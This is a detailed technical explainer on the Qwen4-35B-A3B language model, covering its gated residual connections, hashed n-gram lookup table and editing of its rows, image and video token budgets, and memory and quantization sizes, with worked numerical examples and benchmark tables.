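At one of the 2,048 positions, the rescaled branches might hold 2, 1, −1 and 0.5, with gates of 0.9, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.8. The block then receives (1.8 + 0.1 − 0.2 + 0.4) / 4 = 0.525. Each position has its own four gates, so a block can read mainly from one branch at some positions and from another branch at others. Writing uses a single factor for all 2,048 positions in a branch. The Qwen Team found that finer control helped with reading but made almost no difference to writing.

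The bottleneck of 256 numbers in step 2 keeps the gates and write factors to about 0.34 billion weights across the eighty blocks. Without it, the gates would need an 8,192 by 8,192 matrix in each block. That is 67 million weights per block and 5.4 billion in total, more than the model's active parameter count.

These weights help explain why Qwen reports 3 billion active parameters and Hugging Face reports 3.8 billion. Adding them to the Qwen3.6 totals of 2.95 billion without the embedding table and 3.46 billion with it gives 3.29 and 3.80 billion. The two reported counts are therefore consistent if Qwen excluded the embedding table and Hugging Face included it.

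The branches take no space in the KV cache, because the model doesn't need them to process later tokens. But the hardware has to move four vectors per token through the model instead of one.

### Hyper-connections and DeepSeek's constraint

The gated residual is a variant of hyper-connections, which Zhu and colleagues proposed in 2024. Their design also has several branches, but a block reads each branch with a single weight instead of 2,048, and a small matrix mixes information between the branches at every block.

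Repeated mixing can make training unstable. If each of eighty blocks enlarged the branches by 5%, they would end up about fifty times as large. DeepSeek's version, manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC), prevents this by allowing only mixing matrices that have no negative entries and whose rows and columns each add up to one. If two branches hold 10 and 2, such a matrix might keep 90% of each and exchange the rest, giving 9.2 and 2.8, which still add up to 12. But the difference between the branches shrinks from 8 to 6.4, so frequent mixing also tends to make them alike.

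Qwen's design leaves out the mixing step. To compare the options, the Qwen Team trained models with 25 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, on 560 billion tokens. Loss measures the error in predicting the next token, so lower is better.

| Residual path | Loss | Average of nine benchmarks | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| One branch | 1.617 | 50.9 | 53.9 |
| mHC, same weights for every token | 1.596 | 52.5 | 55.1 |
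| mHC, weights computed for each token | 1.594 | 54.5 | 59.5 |
| Gated residual | 1.590 | 54.7 | 61.2 |

Four branches clearly beat one, and the tested models are close enough in size to Qwen4-35B-A3B for the result to be relevant. There is little reason in the table to prefer the gated residual to the better version of mHC, since the gated residual's average is 0.2 points higher and it leads on only five of the nine benchmarks.

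The better arguments for it are fewer reads and more stable training. Without a mixing step, the hardware reads the four branches one less time in each block. In stress tests at four times the best learning rate, the previous architecture's loss spiked frequently, while training with the new design and optimizer stayed stable. Two runs that differed only in the gate showed that the gate contributed to this stability.

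The results also show that loss can be a poor predictor of benchmark scores. Computing mHC's weights for each token lowered the loss by only 0.002 but raised the average benchmark score by two points. In another test, letting each block read only the two branches with the highest gates hardly affected the loss at first, but the model got worse as training continued.

In another design, Attention Residual, each block attends to the outputs of all earlier blocks instead of reading a few running sums. With a similar gate, it reached a slightly lower loss in 28-layer models, 1.758 compared with 1.762 for the gated residual. But at that depth it needs access to as many as 55 earlier outputs, while Qwen's design has four branches.

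Because the branches don't mix, the Qwen Team could trace what each one carried. One branch preserved the outputs of early attention blocks across many layers, while the other three carried mostly more recent outputs. The model thus learned to use the extra width to address the problem that a single running sum creates.

### From "New York City" to sixteen rows

An n-gram is a sequence of n tokens. In Kellogg's example, the model has reached "City" in "New York City". If each word is one token, the last two tokens are "York City" and the last three are "New York City". The software applies eight hashes to the pair and eight to the triple, and each hash gives the number of one row in the table. Each row has 128 numbers, so the sixteen rows joined end to end form a vector of 2,048 numbers, the same length as one branch.

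A hash is a fixed calculation. In a toy example, the table has 100 rows, "York" is token 17 and "City" is token 42. One hash multiplies the first number by 3 and the second by 5, adds the products, and keeps the last two digits. That gives 51 + 210 = 261, so it selects row 61. A second hash does the same with the factors 7 and 11, which gives 119 + 462 = 581 and selects row 81. Training changes only the numbers stored in the rows, not which rows the hashes select.

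The pair and the triple complement each other. "York City" is also the name of an English football club, so the rows for the pair must cover both meanings, while the rows for "New York City" can represent just the city. When the model hardly saw a triple in training, the pair is more useful.

The idea comes from Engram, a DeepSeek design described in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026). Engram first merges tokens that differ only in details such as capital letters, so "New York City" and "new york city" lead to the same rows. Qwen apparently skips this step. According to *Representation Drift in Continual Learning* (Wu, 2026), the addresses in Flash-Next depend on the raw token numbers, so the model has to learn the same information again in different rows for the lower-case spelling. Cheng and colleagues found that merging was among the three parts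 of their design that reduced loss the most.

### Collisions

The table's 20.48 billion parameters form 160 million rows of 128 numbers. At two bytes per number, the table takes 41 GB, though compressed files are much smaller. A vocabulary of 248,320 tokens, as in Qwen3.6, allows about 62 billion pairs and 15 quadrillion triples. Most never occur in real text, but enough do that many n-grams must share a row (a collision).

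In the toy table, the pair of tokens 2 and 11 collides with "York City" under the first hash, because 6 + 55 also gives row 61. The second hash still distinguishes the two pairs, because tokens 2 and 11 give 14 + 121 = 135, which maps to row 35, while "York City" maps to row 81.

Several hashes work better than one. DeepSeek's design gives each hash its own part of the table. If Qwen divides its 160 million rows evenly in the same way, each hash has 10 million. Eight such parts with 128 numbers per row take as much memory as a single part with 10 million rows of 1,024 numbers. With the single part, two pairs that collided would get the same vector, and the model could not use the lookup to tell them apart. With eight parts, two given pairs have a one in 10 million chance of sharing a row under a given hash, and they almost never share all eight.

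Each row may still contain information about unrelated n-grams, but these differ from row to row, while all eight rows contain information about "York City". If the layer averaged eight equally noisy copies of the same information, the noise would fall to about 35% of its original size.

### The gates at layer 2

The lookup always returns the same vector for the same three tokens, whatever the rest of the text is about. Layer 2 therefore has a gate for each branch, which sets how much of the vector to add. In Engram, the calculation for branch m is

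gate = sigmoid(rescaled branch m · rescaled key m / √d)

Here d is the length of a branch. Each branch has its own learned matrix that turns the lookup vector into a key, and all branches share another matrix that turns the lookup vector into the value to be added. A close match between branch and key might give 2 before the sigmoid, in which case the branch receives 88% of the value, compared with only 5% for a result of −3. Wu describes the same parts in Flash-Next, followed by a short convolution that blends in the lookups of preceding tokens.

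In an article about the football club, a branch that carries the topic could suppress the table's information about the American city. This can happen only after layer 1, because until then each branch contains information about only the current token. Cheng and colleagues tested one table at each layer of a small twelve-layer model. Layer 2 gave the lowest loss, 1.770 compared with 1.808 without a table. Loss was higher with the table at layer 1 or at later layers, which come after the model has already interpreted most short phrases without the table.

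### Addresses known in advance

The row numbers depend only on the tokens, so the software can calculate all of them for a prompt before the model starts. During generation, it can calculate the next sixteen as soon as it has picked a token. Kellogg notes that the server program vLLM fetches the rows from ordinary memory while the graphics card is still working on layer 1.

The software can't know for certain which experts a layer will need until the model reaches that layer, because a router chooses them from a vector that isn't ready until the preceding block finishes.

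The model also reads far less data per token from the table than from the routed experts. Sixteen rows take 4 KiB at 16 bits, while the routed experts for one token have about a billion weights, or 2 GB. Even a prompt of 1,048,576 tokens needs at most 4 GiB from the table, and less in practice because phrases repeat. A few common n-grams account for most lookups, so software can keep their rows in faster memory.

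Cheng and colleagues measured the slowdown on an H800, a data-centre graphics card, with a 100-billion-parameter table in the computer's ordinary memory. Adding the table reduced output by 1.9% for a 4-billion-parameter model, from 9,032 to 8,858 tokens per second, and by 2.8% for an 8-billion-parameter model. Home computers have slower connections and less efficient software, but the table still belongs outside the graphics card. InsiderLLM found that forcing it onto the card made the model about sixty times slower.

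### What a table adds at equal size

Adding a table makes a model larger, so a fair comparison requires removing other parameters. Cheng and colleagues started with a mixture-of-experts model of 26.7 billion parameters, reduced the routed experts in each layer from 72 to 55, and used the freed parameters for a 5.7-billion-parameter table. Both models had 3.8 billion active parameters and trained on the same 262 billion tokens. A third model kept the 55 experts but had an 18.5-billion-parameter table, bringing its total to 39.5 billion parameters.

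| Test | No table | 5.7B table, same total size | 18.5B table, larger total |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.4 | 60.4 | 60.6 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 48.8 | 50.7 | 51.8 |
| PopQA (facts, many of them obscure) | 19.2 | 19.4 | 21.2 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 50.9 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
| MATH | 28.3 | 30.7 | 30.6 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 37.8 | 40.8 | 38.4 |

The model with the smaller table outperformed the model without a table on every benchmark. It gained five points on BBH, which tests reasoning, and less than two on TriviaQA, which tests factual recall, although one would expect a lookup table to help most with facts.

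Cheng and colleagues propose that a table reduces the work of the early layers, which leaves more layers for reasoning. They cite an earlier analysis of the phrase "Diana, Princess of Wales", in which a model without a table represented "Wales" as a country in its first layers and as the person only at layer 6. A model with a table can look up such a phrase at layer 2. By one measure of similarity, layer 5 of the model with the table most resembled layer 12 of the model without it.

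The table may also help attention by reducing the work it does on neighbouring words. Cheng and colleagues extended both models to 32,768 tokens, starting from checkpoints with equal loss. On the RULER test of finding several hidden items at once, the model with the table scored 97.0 and the model without it scored 84.2. On tracing variables through a text, the scores were 87.2 and 77.0. But accuracy at finding a single item was lower with the table, at 97.6 compared with 100.

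Qwen4 keeps all 256 of Qwen3.6's experts and adds the lookup table, so the third column of scores is more relevant than the second. That column shows diminishing returns, since tripling the size of the lookup table improved most results a little but lowered the programming score, which Cheng and colleagues attribute to too little training. Similarly, when the Qwen Team enlarged the n-gram vocabulary in its own tests, the loss kept falling but benchmark scores levelled off.

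At a fixed total size, Cheng and colleagues got the lowest loss by giving the table 20 to 25% of the inactive parameters. Qwen4's table has roughly 40%. That would probably be too much if every parameter required the same resources, but a table row in ordinary memory takes fewer resources to store and use than an expert.

### With the table switched off

Cheng and colleagues also took a trained model and suppressed the table's output, leaving everything else unchanged. The model kept 29 to 44% of its normal score on factual tests, with TriviaQA the lowest, and 81 to 93% on reading comprehension, where the answer is in the text. By Kellogg's calculation from the same results, it kept 58 to 76% on programming and 36 to 67% on tests such as grade-school mathematics.

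The layers can store facts as well as reason with them. A model trained without any table scored 48.8 on TriviaQA, almost as high as one with a table. The layers did not store those facts here because the table was available throughout training. The test therefore shows where this model stored its knowledge, but provides little evidence of how much knowledge the table added.

Switching the table off also gives the later layers inputs unlike any in their training. Some of the damage may come from that rather than from missing knowledge, so Cheng and colleagues put most weight on the two extremes, facts and reading. Even that comparison somewhat overstates how well reading holds up, because some reading tests are multiple-choice. On a four-option test with a normal score of 78, guessing alone would retain 32% of that score, while on TriviaQA it would retain almost nothing.

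None of these percentages was measured on Qwen4's table. DeepSeek's main model with Engram has 30 layers and table modules at layers 2 and 15, while Qwen4 has 40 layers and reads its table only at layer 2. The tables differ in size, the models were trained on different data, and Qwen4 may divide knowledge between its table and its layers differently. A developer could repeat the experiment on Qwen4-35B-A3B by setting the lookup's contribution to zero at layer 2.

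### Changing facts by editing rows

If a table holds many of a model's facts, changing a few rows might correct an outdated fact without retraining the rest of the model. Two studies from October 2026 tested such updates.

*EngramEdit* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026) changes individual facts, such as a person's employer. This is difficult because a differently worded question can lead to other rows, where the old information remains, and because a row may also serve many unrelated texts. The method has the model write several phrasings of the question, then searches for a change to the lookup vector that produces the new answer for all of them. It then spreads that change across the rows, with a higher penalty for changing short or common n-grams.

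A small example shows the effect of the penalty. Say two rows together have to change by 1, with a penalty of 0.1 for a rare triple and 1 for a common pair. The method minimises

(u₁ + u₂ − 1)² + 0.1u₁² + u₂²

The best solution is 0.83 for the triple and 0.08 for the pair. The triple's row, which is rarer, changes about ten times as much as the pair's, and the two values add up to 0.91, slightly less than 1.

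After 2,000 successive edits from the CounterFact dataset, the success rates in percent were:

| Method | Edited questions | New wordings | Unrelated facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 9.5 | 11.2 | 86.8 |
| Training the rows for the original wording | 99.0 | 59.1 | 85.2 |
| EngramEdit | 99.5 | 97.0 | 85.2 |

The middle row shows the effect of wording. After simple training, the model answered the edited question correctly but failed on two of every five rewordings. With EngramEdit, about 2% of new wordings still looked up none of the lookup-table rows changed for that fact, and these accounted for half of the remaining failures. After 5,000 edits, the model kept over 96% of its average score on six general tasks.

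Cai and colleagues ran all their experiments on LongCat-Flash-Lite, which combines the n-gram vectors with the token's own vector at the input, according to vLLM's *longcat flash ngram*. In Qwen4, by contrast, a changed row has to pass four gates at layer 2, and a gate near zero would block the correction. Cai and colleagues extend their equations to gated tables but have not tested the method on one.

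Wu's study used Flash-Next, which is much closer to Qwen4. Wu taught the model word inflection in seven languages, one after another, with 5,000 examples per language. One version changed only rows of the table. The other two used LoRA, which trains small additional matrices alongside the frozen weights. Wu measured how far the model's internal vectors for ordinary mathematics and code moved from their original values, and how much the loss on earlier languages rose as the model learned later ones.

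| Method | Shift on mathematics | Shift on code | Rise in loss on earlier languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table only | 26% | 15% | 0.305 |
| One LoRA for all languages | 97% | 39% | 0.300 |
| New LoRA for each language, merged into the model | 64% | 35% | 0.157 |

Updating the table disturbed mathematics and code least, and the shift on mathematics hardly grew after the first language. But the model learned the difficult languages less well this way and forgot earlier languages about as much as with a single LoRA.

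Internal vectors can shift without the model losing ability. The loss on mathematics fell by about 0.1 with the single LoRA, although its vectors moved the most, while the loss on code rose by 0.08. The table version may have learned less because it could change only about 16 million numbers per language, whereas each full set of LoRA matrices had 2.79 billion. All results come from a single training run for each method.

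Hash collisions may explain why Wu's table edits affected mathematics even though they changed only 0.21% of the rows. If a prompt reads none of the changed rows, the model's calculation is exactly the same as before. A prompt of 100 tokens reads about 1,600 rows, however, so if the hashes spread n-grams evenly, it hits three or four changed rows by collision alone. Only about one such prompt in 28 hits none. Qwen4's table has half as many rows as Flash-Next's, so changing the same number of rows would produce twice as many accidental hits.

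Changes to rows are at least easy to undo, because the software can save the old values and restore them. *Delta N-gram* (2026), a follow-up to Wu's work, keeps all changes in a patch separate from the original table. A 4-million-parameter network writes the patch while the model reads new text, without the backpropagation that ordinary training needs.

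## Image and video input

Qwen4-35B-A3B processes images, video and text in a single sequence. A vision encoder first turns each image or video into visual tokens, which are vectors of 2,048 numbers, the same length as the vectors for text tokens. The model's forty layers then process visual and text tokens together, and both count towards the limit of 1,048,576 tokens.

The model outputs only text, but it can write code that draws a picture. 网易's *35B！阿里Qwen4开源首发* (2026) shows a 3D scene of pixel-style trees that a developer made with the model. The listed inputs do not include audio, so users have to supply a video's soundtrack as a transcript.

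### From pixels to visual tokens

Qwen has published little about the encoder in Qwen4, so the dimensions below are the defaults for Qwen3-VL, an earlier Qwen vision model, in Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*. Qwen4's encoder may differ in size, but a setting on its model card suggests that it uses the same number of pixels per token as Qwen3-VL.

Take a chart of 990 by 670 pixels.

1. The software rounds each side to the nearest multiple of 32, which gives 992 by 672.
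2. It cuts the image into squares of 16 by 16 pixels, called patches. Here there are 62 columns and 42 rows, or 2,604 patches.
3. Each pixel has three numbers, for red, green and blue, so a patch has 768. The encoder expects frames in pairs, as in a video, so the software uses a still image twice and gets 1,536 numbers per patch.
4. A learned matrix turns the 1,536 numbers into a vector of 1,152, and the encoder adds a vector for the patch's position.
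5. The vectors pass through 27 layers of attention and feed-forward networks. Each patch can attend to every other patch, whereas a text token can attend only to earlier ones.
6. The encoder joins the vectors of each block of two by two patches into one vector of 4,608 numbers. A small network reduces it to the 2,048 numbers that Qwen4's layers expect.

The chart becomes a grid of 31 columns and 21 rows, or 651 visual tokens, each covering 32 by 32 pixels. Merging four patches into each token keeps the sequence short for the language model, while the encoder still works on the finer grid of patches.

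With these dimensions, the encoder has about 0.45 billion parameters, nearly all in the 27 layers. Subtracting them from the full download's 56.9 billion leaves a total that rounds to 56 billion, which matches Hugging Face's lower count for Unsloth's compressed copy.

### Rows, columns and time

Two vertically adjacent tokens in the example chart are 31 places apart in the sequence, as far apart as words in neighboring sentences. The model therefore needs information about rows and columns.

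The encoder has 2,304 learned position vectors, one for each square of a 48 by 48 grid. For an image with a different number of patches, the software resizes the grid by interpolating between neighbouring vectors. The language model uses a version of rotary position embedding. In Qwen's earlier vision models, each visual token has three position numbers, for time, row and column, and the attention layers divide their rotating pairs among them. Two vertically adjacent tokens differ only in their row number, by one. Text tokens have the same value for all three numbers, so plain text is handled as in ordinary rotary embedding.

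### Changes from Qwen3.6

Qwen3.6-35B-A3B already accepted images and video, according to NVIDIA's catalogue entry. The changes Qwen announced for the new generation are all in the language model, and it did not mention a new vision encoder. The encoder's design therefore probably stayed much the same, though Qwen may have trained it further. Comparing the `vision_config` sections of the two models' configuration files would show whether its size changed.

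The changes to the language model still affect image input. Qwen4 has four times as much native context for images, but its ten Qwen Sparse Attention (QSA) layers attend to only about 2,048 selected tokens at a time. A 651-token chart with a short question falls below that limit, so these layers attend to all of it. If a larger image pushes the input past the limit, they attend to only some of the tokens.

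The n-gram table probably does little for images, because Qwen's software uses the same placeholder for every visual token. Unless the software makes an exception for images, the table returns the same vector at almost every position in an image, whatever the image contains.

### Token counts for still images

Local Model Watch, citing the model card, reports that Qwen tested the model on charts with a minimum image size (`min_pixels`) of 4096 × 32 × 32, or 4,194,304 pixels, equivalent to a 2,048 × 2,048 image. If each visual token covers 32 × 32 pixels, each chart takes up at least 4,096 tokens.

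The way Qwen wrote the number supports this. For Qwen2.5-VL, which used 14-pixel patches, Qwen wrote such limits as a number of tokens times 28 × 28. The switch to 32 × 32 fits 16-pixel patches merged two by two.

The software enlarges smaller images to reach the minimum. The example chart would grow to 2,496 by 1,696 pixels, or 78 columns and 53 rows of tokens.

| Image | Size after rounding or enlarging | Visual tokens |
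|---|---|---|
| Chart, 990 × 670 | 992 × 672 | 651 |
| The same chart with Qwen's test setting | 2,496 × 1,696 | 4,134 |
| Full HD screenshot, 1,920 × 1,080 | 1,920 × 1,088 | 2,040 |
| A4 page scanned at 300 dots per inch | 2,496 × 3,520 | 8,580 |

After enlargement, each token covers a square of the chart about 13 original pixels on a side instead of 32, although the image contains no new detail. A digit 10 pixels high grows to 25 and spreads over more patches, which should make it easier to tell a 3 from an 8 or to follow a thin line between two gridlines.

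Enlarging the chart also increases computation. The number of patches rises from 2,604 to 16,536, and because every patch attends to every other, the encoder makes about forty times as many comparisons. In the language model, a QSA layer can read only about half of the enlarged chart at a time.

Ordinary users probably won't get this enlargement unless they ask for it. A settings file on Hugging Face for a model that uses Qwen3-VL's image software limits images to between 65,536 and 16,777,216 pixels, or 64 to 16,384 tokens. With those limits, the example chart would stay at 651 tokens. The sample code in Hugging Face's launch post, which らぼまる quotes, loads the image-processing settings from a separate entry rather than Qwen's own, so users may want to check which limits apply.

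About 122 scanned pages of the kind in the table's last row fill the whole context. A typed page usually takes fewer than a thousand tokens as text, so extracting the text first leaves room for many more pages but loses the layout and any figures.

### How many minutes of video fit

For video, the software samples frames at regular intervals and combines them in pairs. Each visual token covers an area of 32 by 32 pixels across two successive sampled frames. Qwen's earlier video software sampled two frames per second by default. At that rate, each second of video produces one pair.

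A small video of 640 by 360 pixels becomes 640 by 352 after rounding, which gives 20 × 11 = 220 tokens per second. The calculation for the full context is then

1,048,576 / 220 = 4,766 seconds, or about 79 minutes

At 1,280 by 720 pixels, the same context holds about 20 minutes of video, and at 1,920 by 1,080 it holds less than nine. In practice the times are a little shorter, because the question and answer also need space and Qwen3-VL's software adds a text timestamp before each pair of frames. Qwen3.6's native context of 262,144 tokens would hold about 20 minutes of the small video.

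A setting called `longest_edge` usually limits the video long before that. Despite its name, it caps the total number of pixels across all sampled frames. In Hugging Face's *Qwen3.5-9B-mlx / video_preprocessor_config.json*, the cap is 25,165,824 pixels. One token covers 2,048 pixels (32 × 32 × 2), so a video of any length gets at most 12,288 tokens, or 1.2% of Qwen4's context. Hugging Face's *Qwen3.5-9B-Base / video_preprocessor_config.json*, for the base version of the same model, has a cap more than nine times as high.

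| `longest_edge` | Most visual tokens | Video that fits at 640 × 352 and two frames per second | Average gap between frames in an hour of video at that size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25,165,824 | 12,288 | 55 seconds | 33 seconds |
| 234,881,024 | 114,688 | 8.7 minutes | 3.5 seconds |
| 2,147,483,648 | 1,048,576 | 79 minutes | 0.5 seconds |

The third limit is simply the one that would fill Qwen4's context, and a user would have to stay somewhat below it.

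When a video exceeds the limit, the software has to shrink the frames or take fewer of them. If it keeps two frames per second for a whole hour, the lowest limit shrinks every frame to 64 by 32 pixels, too small to recognise a face or read a sign. The second limit allows 224 by 128. If the software keeps the frames large and takes one every 33 seconds, as in the last column, the model may miss a brief event such as a goalkeeper dropping the ball.

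According to Local Model Watch, Qwen4's model card recommends raising `longest_edge` for long videos so that the software can sample more frames per second. Some programs also cap the number of frames, and users may have to raise that cap.

The encoder's work grows linearly with the length of the video, because in Qwen3-VL it processes each pair of frames separately. The language model has to connect events at different times. A QSA layer selects about as many tokens as nine seconds of the small video contain, though they can come from anywhere in the 79 minutes. Counting how often a door opens during an hour poses the same difficulty as counting scattered facts in a long text.

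### Scores on charts and video

Two tests on Qwen's model card, ChartoGraphy for charts and VideoIndex for video, clearly concern vision. According to Local Model Watch, Qwen published its results as an image, without a machine-readable table. News reports repeat the rankings but not the vision scores.

In Qwen's results, Qwen4-35B-A3B outscored two other models on VideoIndex, according to 凤凰网: Qwen3.8-Flash, which has more than 100 billion parameters, and Inkling 2 Mini, a recent model from the American company Thinking Machines Lab. 网易 reports that Qwen4-35B-A3B beat Inkling 2 Mini on eleven of Qwen's twelve tests and tied on the other. If ChartoGraphy is one of the twelve, as the model card's footnotes suggest, Qwen4-35B-A3B did at least as well as Inkling 2 Mini on it.

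All of these comparisons come from Qwen, and rankings do not measure how often the model reads a chart correctly. The design of the tests is a better guide to what to expect.

ChartoGraphy is very likely the benchmark that Garre, Mutty and colleagues built at the data company Surge AI and described in *Chartography* (2026). It has 100 questions about charts that professionals use, such as survival curves from cancer trials, wind-speed maps and candlestick charts of share prices. A specialist wrote each question, and three others checked it. Where an answer requires an estimate, the specialist set an acceptable range, such as 140 to 150 miles per hour for one wind map. If a question has several parts, the model must get them all right.

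Garre and colleagues put every question to each model twenty times. Some of the results from July 2026 were:

| Model and setting | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum reasoning | 45.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 35.9% |
| Claude Fable 5, maximum reasoning | 34.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, default reasoning | 21.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 15.9% |

The scores are low partly because Garre and colleagues kept a question only if at least one leading model failed it in a meaningful way. Leading models score 80 to 90% on several older chart tests, which use more bar and line charts with printed values.

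Most failures were perception errors, such as misreading a value on an axis with few labels. More reasoning helped in eleven of twelve comparisons, typically by 4.5 percentage points, but it can't correct a value the model misread at the start. Qwen's choice of a large minimum image size is therefore understandable. The median chart in the benchmark has 0.66 million pixels, about the same as the example above, so Qwen's setting increased its area more than sixfold.

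Enlarging the images also makes Qwen's score harder to compare with those in the table, because Garre and colleagues sent the charts at their original size and left any resizing to each company's system. A fair comparison with Qwen 3.5 Plus would use the same image size for both models. A second run without enlargement would show how much the setting affects the score.

VideoIndex is probably *Video-Index* (2026), which draws on many existing video benchmarks and checks them for shortcuts. One check is for questions that a model can answer from a single frame, which test image recognition and hardly need a video. Others are for questions that a model can answer from the text alone or with the frames in the wrong order. LVBench and MLVU, two common tests for long videos, fail the single-frame check, and Video-MME fails the frame-order check. Video-Holmes is among the benchmarks that pass the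 checks.

Qwen's lead on such a test is better evidence of video understanding than a lead on an unfiltered test would be. But the result also depends on how many frames the model received and at what size, so the ranking may not hold when Qwen4 runs with a limit of 12,288 visual tokens.

### Vision in compressed versions

People who run the model at home mostly use quantized files, and a quantized version that still writes good text could be worse at reading images. Unsloth's guide refers users to its vision results to see which quantized versions Unsloth tested. It also advises leaving memory free for the vision projector, a separate file that contains the encoder. A 0.45-billion-parameter encoder would take about 0.9 GB at 16 bits per weight.

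Because the encoder has its own file, a user can keep it at 16 bits and compress only the language model, which leaves the visual tokens unchanged. Any loss of accuracy then occurs in the language model, where layers with rounded weights may fail to distinguish similar tokens, such as those for two neighbouring points on a curve.

A user can tell the two causes apart by giving the same chart to an 8-bit and a 3-bit version of the model with the same encoder file. If both misread the same label, the image size or the encoder is the more likely cause, and a higher `min_pixels` may help. If only the 3-bit version fails, and does so repeatedly, compression is more likely.

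Garre and colleagues released their charts, questions and test software, so anyone can run this comparison on all 100 charts, but it would need repeated trials. If the uncompressed model answered 20% correctly and the compressed one 17%, the difference would be three charts, which could easily happen by chance in a single run.

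## How much memory the model needs

Qwen's uncompressed files for Qwen4-35B-A3B take up 106 GiB, and Unsloth's smallest compressed version takes up about 21 GB. The n-gram table makes up more than a third of each download, and the computer can keep it outside the graphics card.

A gigabyte (GB) is 1,000,000,000 bytes, and a gibibyte (GiB) is 1,073,741,824, about 7% more. File sizes are usually in GB. Manufacturers also label graphics cards in GB, but the cards hold that number of GiB. An RTX 3090, sold as a 24 GB card, has 24 GiB, so a 24.7 GB file fits on it with about 1 GiB to spare.

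### The parts of the budget

| Part | Size at 16 bits | Size in a typical 4-bit download | Where it can go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main weights | 70 GB | 22 to 23 GB | VRAM, with some or all experts in host RAM |
| N-gram table | 41 GB | 11.5 GB | Host RAM or SSD |
| Multi-token prediction (MTP) module, optional | 3.8 GB | 0.5 to 1.7 GB | VRAM |
| Vision encoder, optional | About 0.9 GB | About 0.9 GB, in its own file | VRAM or host RAM |
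| KV cache for 1,048,576 tokens | 20.6 GiB | The same | Normally VRAM |
| Working buffers | Depends on the program | The same | VRAM |

The cache figure comes from the formula in the section on Qwen Sparse Attention (QSA) and assumes two KV heads. The thirty Gated DeltaNet layers add only about 60 MiB per conversation.

Working buffers hold temporary results, and some of them grow with the context. Suppose a program processes a prompt 512 tokens at a time. Near the end of a million-token prompt, the indexer in one QSA layer scores about 262,144 groups for each of those 512 tokens. Keeping all 134 million scores at four bytes each takes 0.5 GiB, which the next layer can reuse.

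The table can stay on an SSD because the model reads very little of it for each token. llama.cpp maps the file into memory, so the operating system loads each part only when the program reads it. At 4.5 bits per number, the sixteen rows for one token total 1,152 bytes. An SSD typically delivers at least 4 KiB at a time, so the sixteen reads may fetch 64 KiB. Generating 100 tokens per second would then require about 6.4 MB per second, a tiny fraction of what a modern SSD can deliver. Prefill requires far more reads because it processes thousands of tokens per second.

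The routed experts are harder to move out of GPU memory because each token uses about a billion of their weights, which take up hundreds of megabytes even at four bits per weight. An SSD is too slow to read that much data for every token, but host RAM is a workable second choice.

### Checkpoint and file sizes

박정환 gives the sizes of three complete versions from the SGLang documentation. The last column subtracts the n-gram table.

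| Version | Full size | Full size in GB | Without the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 106 GiB | 114 GB | 68 GiB |
| FP8 | 56 GiB | 60 GB | 37 GiB |
| NVFP4 | 44 GiB | 47 GB | About 25 GiB |

NVFP4 is a four-bit format from NVIDIA. If the whole model used it, the files would take about 30 GiB. They are larger than that, so some parts must be stored at higher precision. The table probably uses eight bits per value, which would take 19 GiB. At 16 bits, it would leave only 6 GiB for everything else, which is too little for the experts.

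Home users mostly choose Unsloth's GGUF files. Unsloth's guide lists their sizes with the table left on disk. Each bit width comes in several versions, which compress different parts of the model to different degrees.

| Label | Weights with the table on disk | The same in GiB |
|---|---|---|
| 1-bit | 9.8–10.8 GB | 9.1–10.1 GiB |
| 2-bit | 11.9–16.1 GB | 11.1–15.0 GiB |
| 3-bit | 17.2–19.4 GB | 16.0–18.1 GiB |
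| 4-bit | 20.5–24.7 GB | 19.1–23.0 GiB |
| 5-bit | 25.9–27.8 GB | 24.1–25.9 GiB |
| 6-bit | 29.2–30.5 GB | 27.2–28.4 GiB |
| 8-bit | 40.5 GB | 37.7 GiB |

The bit counts in the labels are nominal. For example, the smallest "1-bit" version takes up 9.8 GB for roughly 37 billion weights, an average of more than two bits per weight.

Unsloth stores the table in a separate file, which InsiderLLM found is identical in every version from the smallest to the largest 4-bit one. Choosing a smaller version therefore shrinks only the file that holds the rest of the model. In the smallest version, the table makes up more than half of the download. The 8-bit version has a larger table, which brings its total to 62.3 GB.

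At four bits, a "35B" model should take 17.5 GB. The popular version UD-Q4_K_M takes 35.18 GB, for these reasons:

| | GB |
|---|---|
| 35 billion weights at exactly four bits | 17.5 |
| Scales, which raise the average to 4.5 bits | + 2.2 |
| MTP module and parts at higher precision | + 4.0 |
| N-gram table, 20.5 billion weights at 4.5 bits | + 11.5 |
| Total | 35.2 |

It is a coincidence that the number of gigabytes matches the number in the model's name.

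### What compression costs in accuracy

Aleinikov (2026), in *Qwen 4 (Qwen4-35B-A3B)*, writes that Unsloth's UD-IQ4_XS, one of the 4-bit versions, retains 95.2% of the original model's "reasoning accuracy". Aleinikov ran no tests, and the figure probably measures something other than reasoning accuracy. Unsloth normally publishes percentages for top-1 agreement, which is how often the original and compressed models assign the highest probability to the same next token when given the same text.

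At 95.2%, the two models would differ on about one token in 21. Many of these differences are harmless, because the original may have had two almost equally good candidates. In other cases the top token stays the same while the probabilities behind it change a lot. KL divergence captures both effects. For each position it is

KL = sum over all tokens of p × ln(p / q)

where p is the original model's probability for a token and q the compressed model's. Identical predictions give zero. Take two positions where the only plausible words are "yes" and "no":

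| Original | Compressed | Same top token? | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% yes, 49% no | 49% yes, 51% no | No | 0.0008 |
| 90% yes, 10% no | 60% yes, 40% no | Yes | 0.23 |

Under top-1 agreement, the first row counts as a failure and the second as a success, although compression did far more damage in the second. A program that picks words at random according to the second row's probabilities would write "no" four times as often after compression as before.

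Both measures compare one token at a time, but in a real answer each token depends on the ones the model has already generated. If two models agree on 95.2% of tokens and the disagreements are independent, they will produce the same 32 tokens in a row only about 21% of the time. Unsloth therefore also runs a test called Divergence-300, in which the original and the compressed model each continue 300 texts for 32 tokens. The texts include programming tasks, competition mathematics and long documents. This test still measures similarity to the original rather than correctness, and a differently worded answer can be just as correct.

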